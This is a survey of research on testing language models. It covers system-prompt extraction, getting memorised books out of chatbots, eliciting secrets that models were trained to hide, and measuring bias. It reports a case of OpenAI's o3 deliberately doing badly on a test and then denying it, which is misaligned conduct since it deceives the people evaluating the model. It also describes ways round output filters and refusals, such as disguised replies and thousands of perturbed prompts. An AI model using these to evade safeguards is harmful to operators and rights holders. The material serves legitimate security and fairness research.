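Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tried to extract known prompts from 11 models. They wrote five queries asking a model to repeat the text it had received, and had GPT-4 paraphrase these into 100 more. An extraction counted as a success if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Averaged over three collections of prompts, the success rate ranged from 67.9% for the small model Alpaca-7B to 95.2% for Llama-2-chat-70B. For GPT-4 it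 was 86.0%, and recovering a prompt cost less than a dollar.

They also tested whether an attacker who didn't have the original prompts could tell when an extraction had succeeded. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of an extraction was genuine, based on how well it agreed with other extractions of the same prompt. When this estimate was high, the prompt had leaked in more than 90% of cases on most of the models examined, and in about 80% on Alpaca-7B. Agreement was therefore good evidence of a leak in this experiment, but every model had a prompt to reveal, so the experiment did not test agreement on models without one.

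Filtering the output helped against the original attack but not against a modified one. The researchers blocked every reply that shared five consecutive words with the prompt, which cut the success rate to zero on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then asked models to disguise their replies, for instance by putting a symbol between the words. This restored the success rate to between 68% and 80% on Llama-2-chat-70B, depending on the collection. Alpaca-7B still leaked almost nothing because it couldn't follow the instructions to disguise its replies, so the more capable model was easier to exploit, as with encoded requests for harmful content.

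Zhang and colleagues also attacked live services by asking for the prompt in another language and translating the answer back. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could compare the result with an already public version of the prompt. Extractions in several languages agreed with each other, but they lacked three sentences of the public version and contained one that wasn't in it. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic may have updated the prompt in the meantime. That is plausible, but the extractions would also agree if the model left out the same three sentences every time.

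The same problem affects a much bolder result in *Just Ask*. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that they extracted the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they attacked. Their program chooses among 28 attack techniques, favouring those that have worked and those it has rarely tried. They did not have the original prompts for most of the models, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced texts with an average similarity of at least 0.7.

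Zheng and colleagues classified 68% of the extracted texts as containing little more than the model's identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Only the text extracted from Grok was verbatim. Many assistants could write such a description without having a system prompt, and a model accessed directly through an API may not have one. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, so a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy.

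Their evidence is stronger where they could compare the extracted text with an original. The text they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt published by its developer, xAI. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, revealed 6,973 tokens of instructions when asked directly. It then extracted the prompts of the subagents it works with, one of which closely matched a version that other people had recovered from the software. For two other programming tools with public source code, the similarity was 0.87 and 0.67. Sophisticated techniques weren't always necessary. With three attempts each on Claude Sonnet 4, a plain request scored 0.80 and the full method 0.76, although the full method did better with five.

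Telling a model to keep its prompt secret made little difference. In a test with known prompts on four models, this instruction lowered the average similarity between the extracted and actual prompts from 0.72 to 0.68, and Claude Opus 4.5 revealed slightly more with it than without it. A detailed description of the attack techniques lowered the average to 0.59. These averages don't show whether any particular secret was revealed.

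*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) includes a measure closer to the actual harm, which scores an extracted prompt by how much it improves a later attack. The exact wording of an exception to a safety rule could score highly even if the attacker recovered nothing else, while generic advice to be helpful would score close to zero. The paper also tests agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers.

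### Memorised text

Carlini and colleagues published the original study of training-data extraction from language models in 2021. They excluded prompts that contain the passage the tester hopes to extract, because a model can repeat any text it receives. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the next major step, in which Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever and it eventually began to output passages from its training data. OpenAI hadn't published that data, so Nasr's team searched for the passages in a large collection of text that the model had probably seen, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

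Later researchers recovered whole books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a 90% probability would produce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time.

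Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. But it had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages that it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter*, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. The researchers could make the model generate nearly all of *Harry Potter* from its opening words alone. Even an accurate low average therefore doesn't show how much of a particular book a model has memorised.

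To check that these weren't coincidences, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the Llama models' training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In one of those books, Phi 4 could complete only famous passages that the author had quoted, including verses from the King James Bible.

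Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't calculate these probabilities and the models may refuse. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four of these chatbots. They supplied the first sentence or two of a book and asked for an exact continuation. If a model refused, they tried up to 10,000 versions of the instruction, with random changes to its spelling and word order, until one worked. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book. The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel.

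| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. Extraction also worked unusually well on *Harry Potter*, as most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter, so the experiment didn't measure how much of the rest it had memorised.

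The researchers counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 matching words. Their test on *A Game of Thrones* shows why the rule had to be so strict. GPT-4.1 continued the story with the right characters in the right setting, and a reader without the book could easily have mistaken the result for the original. None of it met the standard, so the share recovered was zero. As a further check, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and no model could continue even its opening.

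A model that refuses to recite a book may still contain it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three production models on one author's work made them reproduce passages by unrelated authors. This attack needs more than prompting, but it means that testers who fail to extract a text by prompting have poor evidence that it isn't in the weights. The legal significance of such copies is unsettled. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that memorised text can infringe copyright both in the model and in its output.

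How long a match has to be depends on how predictable the text is. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing each passage with similar passages that the model can't have seen. Suppose a tester has $N$ unseen passages and calculates a score for each, such as the probability that the model reproduces it. For a passage $s$ that the model may have memorised, the tester calculates

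$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If $s$ scores higher than each of 99 unseen passages, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01. An unseen passage of the same kind would score that well at most one time in 100, so memorisation is the better explanation. The method also handles prompts that contain the answer, because a model asked to repeat a passage repeats unseen ones just as well. No passage then scores unusually high, so the tester can't claim memorisation.

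The researchers applied this to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it matched 7.5% of the older passages, compared with 1.8% expected from predictability alone. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be false. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and even the 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

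The comparison can also detect memorised text that no attacker could realistically obtain. By this test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At a thousand attempts a second, the least likely of the memorised passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear. "Extractable Memorization From First Principles" reserves the term "extractably memorized" for text that passes the comparison and that a tester can reproduce in a realistic number of attempts. Someone worried about leaked personal data needs the smaller figure, while a court deciding whether the weights contain a copy might care about the larger one.

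### Knowledge a model was trained to conceal

Models sometimes withhold what they know. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional test and then denied it. An auditor who suspects a model of this has no original text to check its confession against. Cywiński and colleagues therefore chose the secrets themselves and trained models to keep them, so that they could check the answers.

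One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed hidden instructions written in Base64 but refused to decode them. A third answered questions as if the user were a woman, or in other versions a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. The researchers confirmed that each model used its secret. They then gave the results of each extraction method to a smaller model, the auditor, which had to guess the secret.

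The two most effective methods used prefilling. In one, the tester began the model's reply with words that started to state its secret. In the other, the tester began the user's next message, and the model completed the user's guess. Training had taught the model to keep its secret when it wrote as the assistant, and this may not carry over when it writes as the user. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instructions and the user's gender. They worked less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped. Many-shot prompts in which an assistant gave away secrets didn't work, possibly because these models could read only a limited amount of text.

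The researchers also looked for the secrets in the models' internal activations, for example by finding which words ranked highest in the middle layers. This helped the auditor, though less than prefilling did. To check that this analysis wasn't just producing suggestive words, they applied it to the original models, which had no secrets. It didn't help the auditor there, except slightly with the Base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

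An auditor of a real model would need a similar control for prefilling. If the auditor begins a model's reply with the announcement of a secret, the model will probably go on to supply one, even if it has none. The answer is stronger evidence if an otherwise similar model without the suspected training doesn't give it, and if it correctly predicts something about the audited model's behaviour.

The experiments also made the auditor's job easier than it would be in practice. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and it had only two options for the user's gender, so guessing would be right half the time. The secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning, which can leave unusually clear traces, so secrets that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find. In an earlier version of the study, Cywiński and colleagues hadn't mixed unrelated conversations into the training data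 for two of the groups, and this made the methods that read activations look unrealistically effective on the secret word.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

Security organisations and developers disagree about how much a leaked system prompt matters. OWASP lists hidden context exposure among the main risks. But Anthropic doesn't consider techniques that reveal Claude's system prompt cybersecurity risks and doesn't intend to prevent them. It also publishes its own system prompts.

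Much of the disagreement stems from differences in what prompts contain. Anthropic wrote its published prompts knowing that everyone could read them, so extracting one gives an attacker nothing new, but the lender's prompt contains a figure that applicants could exploit. Zheng and colleagues also argue that a leaked prompt helps attackers plan jailbreaks by showing them which exceptions to exploit. That risk is real, but extractions succeed so often that operators should expect safeguards that depend on secrecy to fail. Operators that build on Claude also can't count on Anthropic to keep their prompts confidential.

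The lender should therefore write its system prompt as if customers will read it, and keep the threshold out of the prompt. Ordinary software can compare an applicant's income with the threshold and pass the assistant only a yes or no. The software should also protect private data by checking who has logged in and fetching only that customer's records. The model can't copy another customer's bank statement into a reply if the statement never enters its context.

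Moving the threshold into the software doesn't fully protect it, because the software's decisions still reveal information about it. Someone who can submit any income and knows the threshold is between 0 and 10,000 euros could try 5,000, then 2,500 or 7,500 depending on the decision, and keep halving the range. After 14 tries, they would know the threshold to within a euro. The lender can prevent this by limiting the number of checks per applicant, or by checking only income it has verified.

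## Revealing bias

Bias usually shows only as a difference between groups over many replies, each of which may look acceptable by itself. If the assistant advises an applicant called Fatima to wait before applying, that reply proves almost nothing, because an applicant called Emma might get the same advice on the next attempt. By contrast, a single reply that contains the lender's threshold is enough to prove a leak, and a single fake pay slip is enough to prove that someone got past the guardrails. Taxonomies of attacks have no row for bias, partly because a biased assistant needn't break any rule.

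### Measuring a difference

A counterfactual test sends the same prompt twice with one attribute changed, such as the applicant's name. A person or program then scores both replies. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the replies to question $i$ for groups A and B, and $s$ is the score, the disparity over $n$ pairs is the difference between the two mean scores:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(a_i) - s(b_i)\right] = \bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$$

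Suppose the lender's tester writes 200 questions about loans and sends each one twice, once from Emma and once from Fatima. The tester scores the replies from 1 (very discouraging) to 5 (very encouraging). Emma's replies average 3.9 and Fatima's 3.7, so $D$ is 0.2. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{1.0}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.14$$

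The true difference is probably between 0.06 and 0.34, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error would be 0.28, and the same difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive because some questions get encouraging answers whoever asks them. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1.2, sending 200 questions from Emma and 200 unrelated ones from Fatima would give a margin of error of about 0.24, too wide to detect the difference.

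A result for two names applies only to those names. Names such as Emma and Fatima may suggest different religions, ages or incomes, so a tester needs many names per group to find out what the model responds to. Searching for bias also creates false alarms. A tester who compares 20 pairs of names at the 95% confidence level will find, on average, about one difference by chance even if the model treats everyone equally. Any difference found by searching needs a second test on new questions.

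### Associations behind neutral answers

Direct questions about a group reveal little, because developers train models to reject stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 several standard bias tests and found little or no bias. When a question invited a stereotype but didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

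They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and psychologists check whether they are faster when the categories fit a stereotype. The version for language models uses choices instead of reaction times. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. For labels $a$ and $b$, and the sets of words $X_a$ and $X_b$ that stereotypes link to them, the score is

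$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)} + \frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)} - 1$$

Here $N(a,X_a)$ is the number of words from $X_a$ that the model labeled $a$. A score of 1 means that every label follows the stereotype, 0 means that the labels are balanced, and −1 means that every label reverses the stereotype. In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 labeled five humanities and two sciences "girl", and five sciences and two humanities "boy", for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another reply, it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", for a score of 1.

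Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family and found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The larger models tended to score higher for bias.

In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which role to give each. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and those with white names for higher-status ones. Given a married couple called Julia and Ben, it was more likely to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. Across the eight models, these decisions also showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the effect was weaker than on the word lists. The models refused about 20% of the decisions but none of the word lists, so safety training had some effect on the decisions.

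GPT-4 was much less biased when it gave a yes-or-no judgement on one person at a time. For example, it approved science for female students 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

Scores on the word lists partly predicted the decisions. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in the word score. However, its labelled word list was in the context when it made the decision, so it may have been continuing its own pattern. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions they posed closely mirror the word lists, which makes the link weaker evidence about real hiring or lending. They also don't think a model should be free of all such associations, because it then couldn't recognise a stereotype.

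GPT-4 largely failed to find bias in its own decisions when researchers had it review them. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) uses this kind of comparison as its method, giving a model an association test and then having the model assess its own answers.

### A retest with reasoning

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models, with and without reasoning before the answer. They used 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study and ran each 50 times per model and setting. The table gives average scores, with margins of error of about 0.05.

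| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

More than a year after the original tests, all four models still had substantial scores without reasoning. Reasoning cut the score by about 70% for Claude and hardly changed it for Gemini. The Claude result is better evidence of reasoning's effect than the OpenAI one, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while GPT-4.1 and o3 may differ in other ways.

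Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning weakens word associations of every kind. They used words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear near unpleasant and pleasant words respectively. Reasoning didn't significantly change these associations in any model. They therefore suggest that reasoning brings in the values that developers taught the model, which cover race and gender but not neutral words like these.

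Reasoning also had the least effect on skin tone and body weight. Words such as "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people, so part of those scores may not reflect social bias. Apsel and Jones caution that a reasoning model may have less bias or may only do better on this test. Either way, an operator who turns reasoning off to save money could get a more biased system than the one the developer tested.

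### Judging people by dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested models for racial bias without mentioning race in the prompts. They adapted the matched-guise test, which dates from 1960 according to *Aligning to What?* (2025). In the original test, people hear an excerpt in two accents and answer questions about the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or Standard American English and examined which traits, jobs and verdicts the models linked to the writer.

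The 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* reports that language models matched speakers of African American English with significantly less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in that dialect. Larger models were no less biased. Training with human feedback mainly suppressed open stereotypes, so it widened the gap between what models produced when African Americans were explicitly mentioned and what they produced from dialect alone.

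Newer models still show the effect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The researchers ran every rating five times and took the most common score. To measure the size of the bias, they divided the mean difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. By that measure, the lender's result would be 0.2/1.0, or 0.2.

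They also compared the probabilities behind the scores. A model might give both tweets a 3 but have come closer to giving one of them a 2, and comparing only the final scores would miss this.

The models rated the African American tweets as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and as more aggressive. The differences grew when a model rated both tweets side by side, which agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding about relative decisions. However, covert bias didn't consistently grow this way in other versions of Llama. Training Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the same score reduced the differences on some traits when it rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it rated them side by side.

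Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, although Hofmann and colleagues had found that models were more careful when a prompt named the group. The label may not have triggered what the models learned in safety training, because it named a dialect rather than a race. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *Aligning to What?* associated mostly unfavourable traits with African Americans even when the prompts named them.

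The tweets are imperfect counterfactual pairs because the two versions may differ in more than dialect. The African American English versions are real tweets, while paid annotators wrote the standard versions as translations. The annotators may also have tidied up hasty messages, which could account for some of the difference in "articulation".

### Getting past refusals

Some models decline to compare groups, and a tester may then turn to jailbreak techniques. If the lender's assistant refuses to say whether Emma or Fatima is more likely to miss a payment, the tester could present the question as dialogue for a film, encode it or build up to it over several turns. The Italian students who attacked Minerva-7B used such techniques to elicit gender and ethnic bias, and *CoBia* (2025) uses constructed conversations to trigger societal biases that otherwise stay hidden.

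If the assistant then writes an insult about Fatima's ethnic group, the tester has bypassed its safeguards and obtained a harmful output. This doesn't yet show bias, because the same film script might have produced an equally offensive line about Emma's group. To test for bias, the tester would need to run the same attack with the groups swapped.

Suppose a role-play attack produces insults about group A in 60 of 100 attempts and about group B in 58. The 2-point difference is far below the margin of error of about 14 points, so the test shows weak guardrails but doesn't show a disparity. If the second figure were 30, the difference would far exceed the margin, and the guardrails would protect one group better than the other. A benchmark that reports only the overall rate of biased replies can't distinguish these cases.

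Tests for bias also need to count refusals. If the assistant answers questions about Emma's group but refuses the same questions about Fatima's, averages that exclude refusals won't show the difference.

### Red teaming in nine countries

Testers can only look for stereotypes they recognise, and most bias tests come from the United States. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence therefore recruited experts in language and culture from nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first listed the biases that mattered most in their own countries. The Indian experts gave priority to caste, while the Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in their country works against the young.

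In November 2024, 54 participants tested Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and two models built for multilingual use, without knowing which was which. The organisers told them to write like ordinary users and avoid prompt injection, and gave more points to those who succeeded with fewer prompts. Participants flagged replies they considered biased, and annotators decided which ones counted.

| Language of the prompts | Replies flagged | Replies accepted as biased | Share accepted |
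|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

Most of the accepted replies (86.1%) took only one prompt each. Biased replies are therefore easy to find, but the results don't show how often they occur, because nobody counted the harmless replies that participants passed over.

IMDA takes the gap between languages as a sign that guardrails work less well outside English, while noting that participants' language skills also affected the gap. The annotators may have affected it too, since staff connected with IMDA judged the English replies and an annotator from each country judged the replies in that country's language. If the English judges were stricter, the shares accepted would differ even if the guardrails worked equally well in every language.

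A participant asked a model for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, without naming them. The model called the gambler Kok Wei (a Chinese name), the drunk Siva (Indian) and the drug user Razif (Malay). The participant flagged this for repeating local stereotypes about race and vice, which a foreign tester might not have noticed. But a single reply is limited evidence of bias. Three names can be matched to three crimes in six ways, so a model assigning these names at random would produce this combination once in six attempts on average. If it appeared in 40 out of 60 dialogues, instead of the expected 10, the evidence would be very strong.

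The next challenge, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), tested AI applications for data leaks and didn't repeat the earlier test on newer models. It had more than 80 participants from 14 countries.

### Tests of political slant

Developers test for political slant by writing prompts from opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might request an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other an essay in favour of the Republicans'. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether both replies are equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

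Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as about equal. The comparison between the Claude models and GPT-5 is less fair than it looks, because the Claude models had a system prompt that encourages balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The score measures how evenly a model treats both sides, but doesn't show which side gets the worse answer.

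Separate measures track how often a model refuses and how often its replies mention opposing views. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although the two models were almost equally even-handed. A model can be even-handed by adding objections to both essays or to neither.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) varies the emotional pressure as well. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and charged versions from each side. GPT-5 scores the replies from 0 to 1 on five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or amplifying the user's anger. The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. GPT-5's own replies scored about 30% lower for bias than those of earlier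 models, for which OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o).

Charged liberal prompts affected the models more than charged conservative ones. This may show a political leaning, but the prompts differ in more than their politics. On immigration, the charged liberal question accuses the government of racism and mentions children dying, while the conservative one describes an invasion and proposes using the army. One may be more provocative. A counterfactual test would need to change only the political side.

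OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use show any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in 100 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

### Do leading prompts create the bias?

Many of these tests push a model towards a choice that it might never make otherwise. For example, a Korean participant in Singapore described three people, from Seoul, Jeolla and Gyeongsang, and begged the model to pick the prettiest without explaining its choice. It picked the person from Seoul. A critic could fairly object that the participant had demanded a biased answer.

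Seoul also came first in the list. IMDA noticed that models may favor whichever option they read first, and recommends reversing the order to check. Suppose the lender's assistant has to name the safer borrower of two applicants with identical finances. It picks Emma 90% of the time when her name comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. That averages 60%, compared with 50% for a model that always picked the first name. Most of the apparent preference for Emma in the first version therefore came from her position, but 10 percentage points of it remain.

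Bai and colleagues shuffled the labels and words in their prompts. They also used several wordings and had the models write new profiles before each decision, so that one odd phrase couldn't produce the result. A leading prompt pushes a model to choose, but it doesn't push the model towards the same group every time if the order and wording vary at random. A leading prompt therefore can't explain a consistent difference in a balanced test, though it can explain many single replies from red teaming.

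Testing for bias also requires a comparison when the prompt itself supplies the stereotype. A Thai team gave a model an insulting and incorrect meaning for an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. This shows that the model deferred to the user or didn't know the idiom. To show bias against women, the team would have to try equally false insults about men and find that the model corrected them more often.

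The objection that a forced choice is artificial matters more for some products than for others. For a lender's assistant that advises one applicant at a time, separate ratings are a better guide to what customers experience. A tool that ranks job applicants has to compare people, so side-by-side tests, which usually find more bias, are more realistic.

### When judges disagree about fairness

People judging bias may disagree because they have different standards, whereas an expert can correct someone who misjudges whether a pay slip is usable. In a test in Singapore, a model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. A participant flagged the reply for ignoring other regions, but IMDA points out that many people in India look for a partner from a similar background. The annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would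 have preferred a scale.

The counterfactual test counts any difference between groups as a disparity, which is itself a judgment about what is fair. If the lender's assistant tells Fatima but not Ben about a grant for women who start businesses, the test will record unequal treatment, though many people would think it fairer to mention the grant only to those who can get it. The formula for correcting a judge's errors can't settle which standard is right, because it requires labels that people agree on.

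Political bias is also hard to measure because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it has no agreed definition. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. High agreement shows that the models apply the grading instructions consistently, but those instructions could still describe fairness poorly. The two models differed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

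The public may use yet another standard. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. A model can score high for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for both parties on request and still seem slanted when someone asks an open question.

Automated judges can also be biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested model judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several. If a judge scores replies addressed to Fatima 0.1 points too low, the lender's measured disparity of 0.2 is twice the true figure, and testing more pairs won't correct the error. The tester can remove names from the replies before the judge scores them, but a reply may still reveal the group in other ways, such as by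 mentioning an Islamic mortgage.

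## How adversarial testing differs from reliability testing

Suppose the lender's testers send the assistant 3,000 questions drawn at random from real customer chats, and every reply is acceptable. The next morning, the forger gets his pay slip on the eleventh attempt. Both results can be true because the testers measured how the assistant handles typical questions, while the forger was searching for an unusual one that would work.

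Reliability testing measures how often a model is right on inputs from ordinary use. If $U$ is the distribution of those inputs and $f(x)$ is the reply to input $x$, then

$$\text{reliability} = \mathbb{P}_{x \sim U}\left[f(x)\ \text{is right}\right]$$

Adversarial testing measures what someone who chooses the inputs can achieve within a budget $B$ of queries, time, money or computation:

$$\text{vulnerability}(B) = \max_{\pi\,:\,\text{cost}(\pi) \le B} \mathbb{P}\left[\pi\ \text{achieves the attacker's goal}\right]$$

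Here $\pi$ is a complete strategy for attacking the model, including what to try after a refusal. The formula does not include the distribution $U$ because an attacker does not care how rarely customers type a prompt that works.

Nobody can try every strategy, so testers report the success rate of the best one they tried, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, formalizes a related point, that an attack success rate estimates a model's vulnerability only with respect to a fixed family of attacks. An attack from outside the family may succeed far more often, even if the original measurement was accurate.

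### One success or no failures

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once, while a user may need every answer to be right. If something has a probability $p$ of happening on each of $k$ independent tries, then

$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad P(\text{every time}) = p^k$$

A model that looks dependable because it fails on only 1% of tries still has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98, of failing at least once in 392 tries.

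These formulas assume that every try has the same probability of success and that no result affects another. Suppose the lender's tester has 100 forbidden requests, and the assistant complies with 1% of them on average in a single try. If each request has a 1% chance, 392 tries at each will get about 98 of the 100 answered. But if one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, and the same number of tries will get only that one answered. The tester therefore can't predict a persistent attacker's success from the average single-try rate alone.

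Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied the stricter standard, being right every time, to tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and collected six answers to each prompt from 18 models. If a model gets $c$ of its $n$ answers right, the probability that $k$ of them picked at random are all right is

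$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that answers a prompt correctly five times out of six scores 83% on a single try. If four of those six answers are picked at random, the probability that all four are right is 5/15, or 33%, and the probability that at least one is right is 100%. For a whole family of four prompts, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of getting all four answers right on each prompt, so a model had to be right 16 times.

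The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed the 16-answer standard on only 85.8% of families. The last column of the table shows the single-try rate raised to the sixteenth power, which would be the 16-answer score if every answer were independent and equally likely to be right.

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right | All 16, if independent |
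|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did much better than they would have if their failures were independent, because the failures cluster on particular prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. When prompts were reworded instead of repeated, failing one only weakly predicted failing the others in its family, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% is close to the 77.4% expected if the four prompts failed independently. If refusals behave the same way, an attacker gains more from rewording a refused request than from sending it again, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test any attacks.

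Refusals counted as failures because all the tasks are harmless. They lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the 16-answer standard by 4.4 percentage points. In a test with harmful requests, refusing would be the right answer.

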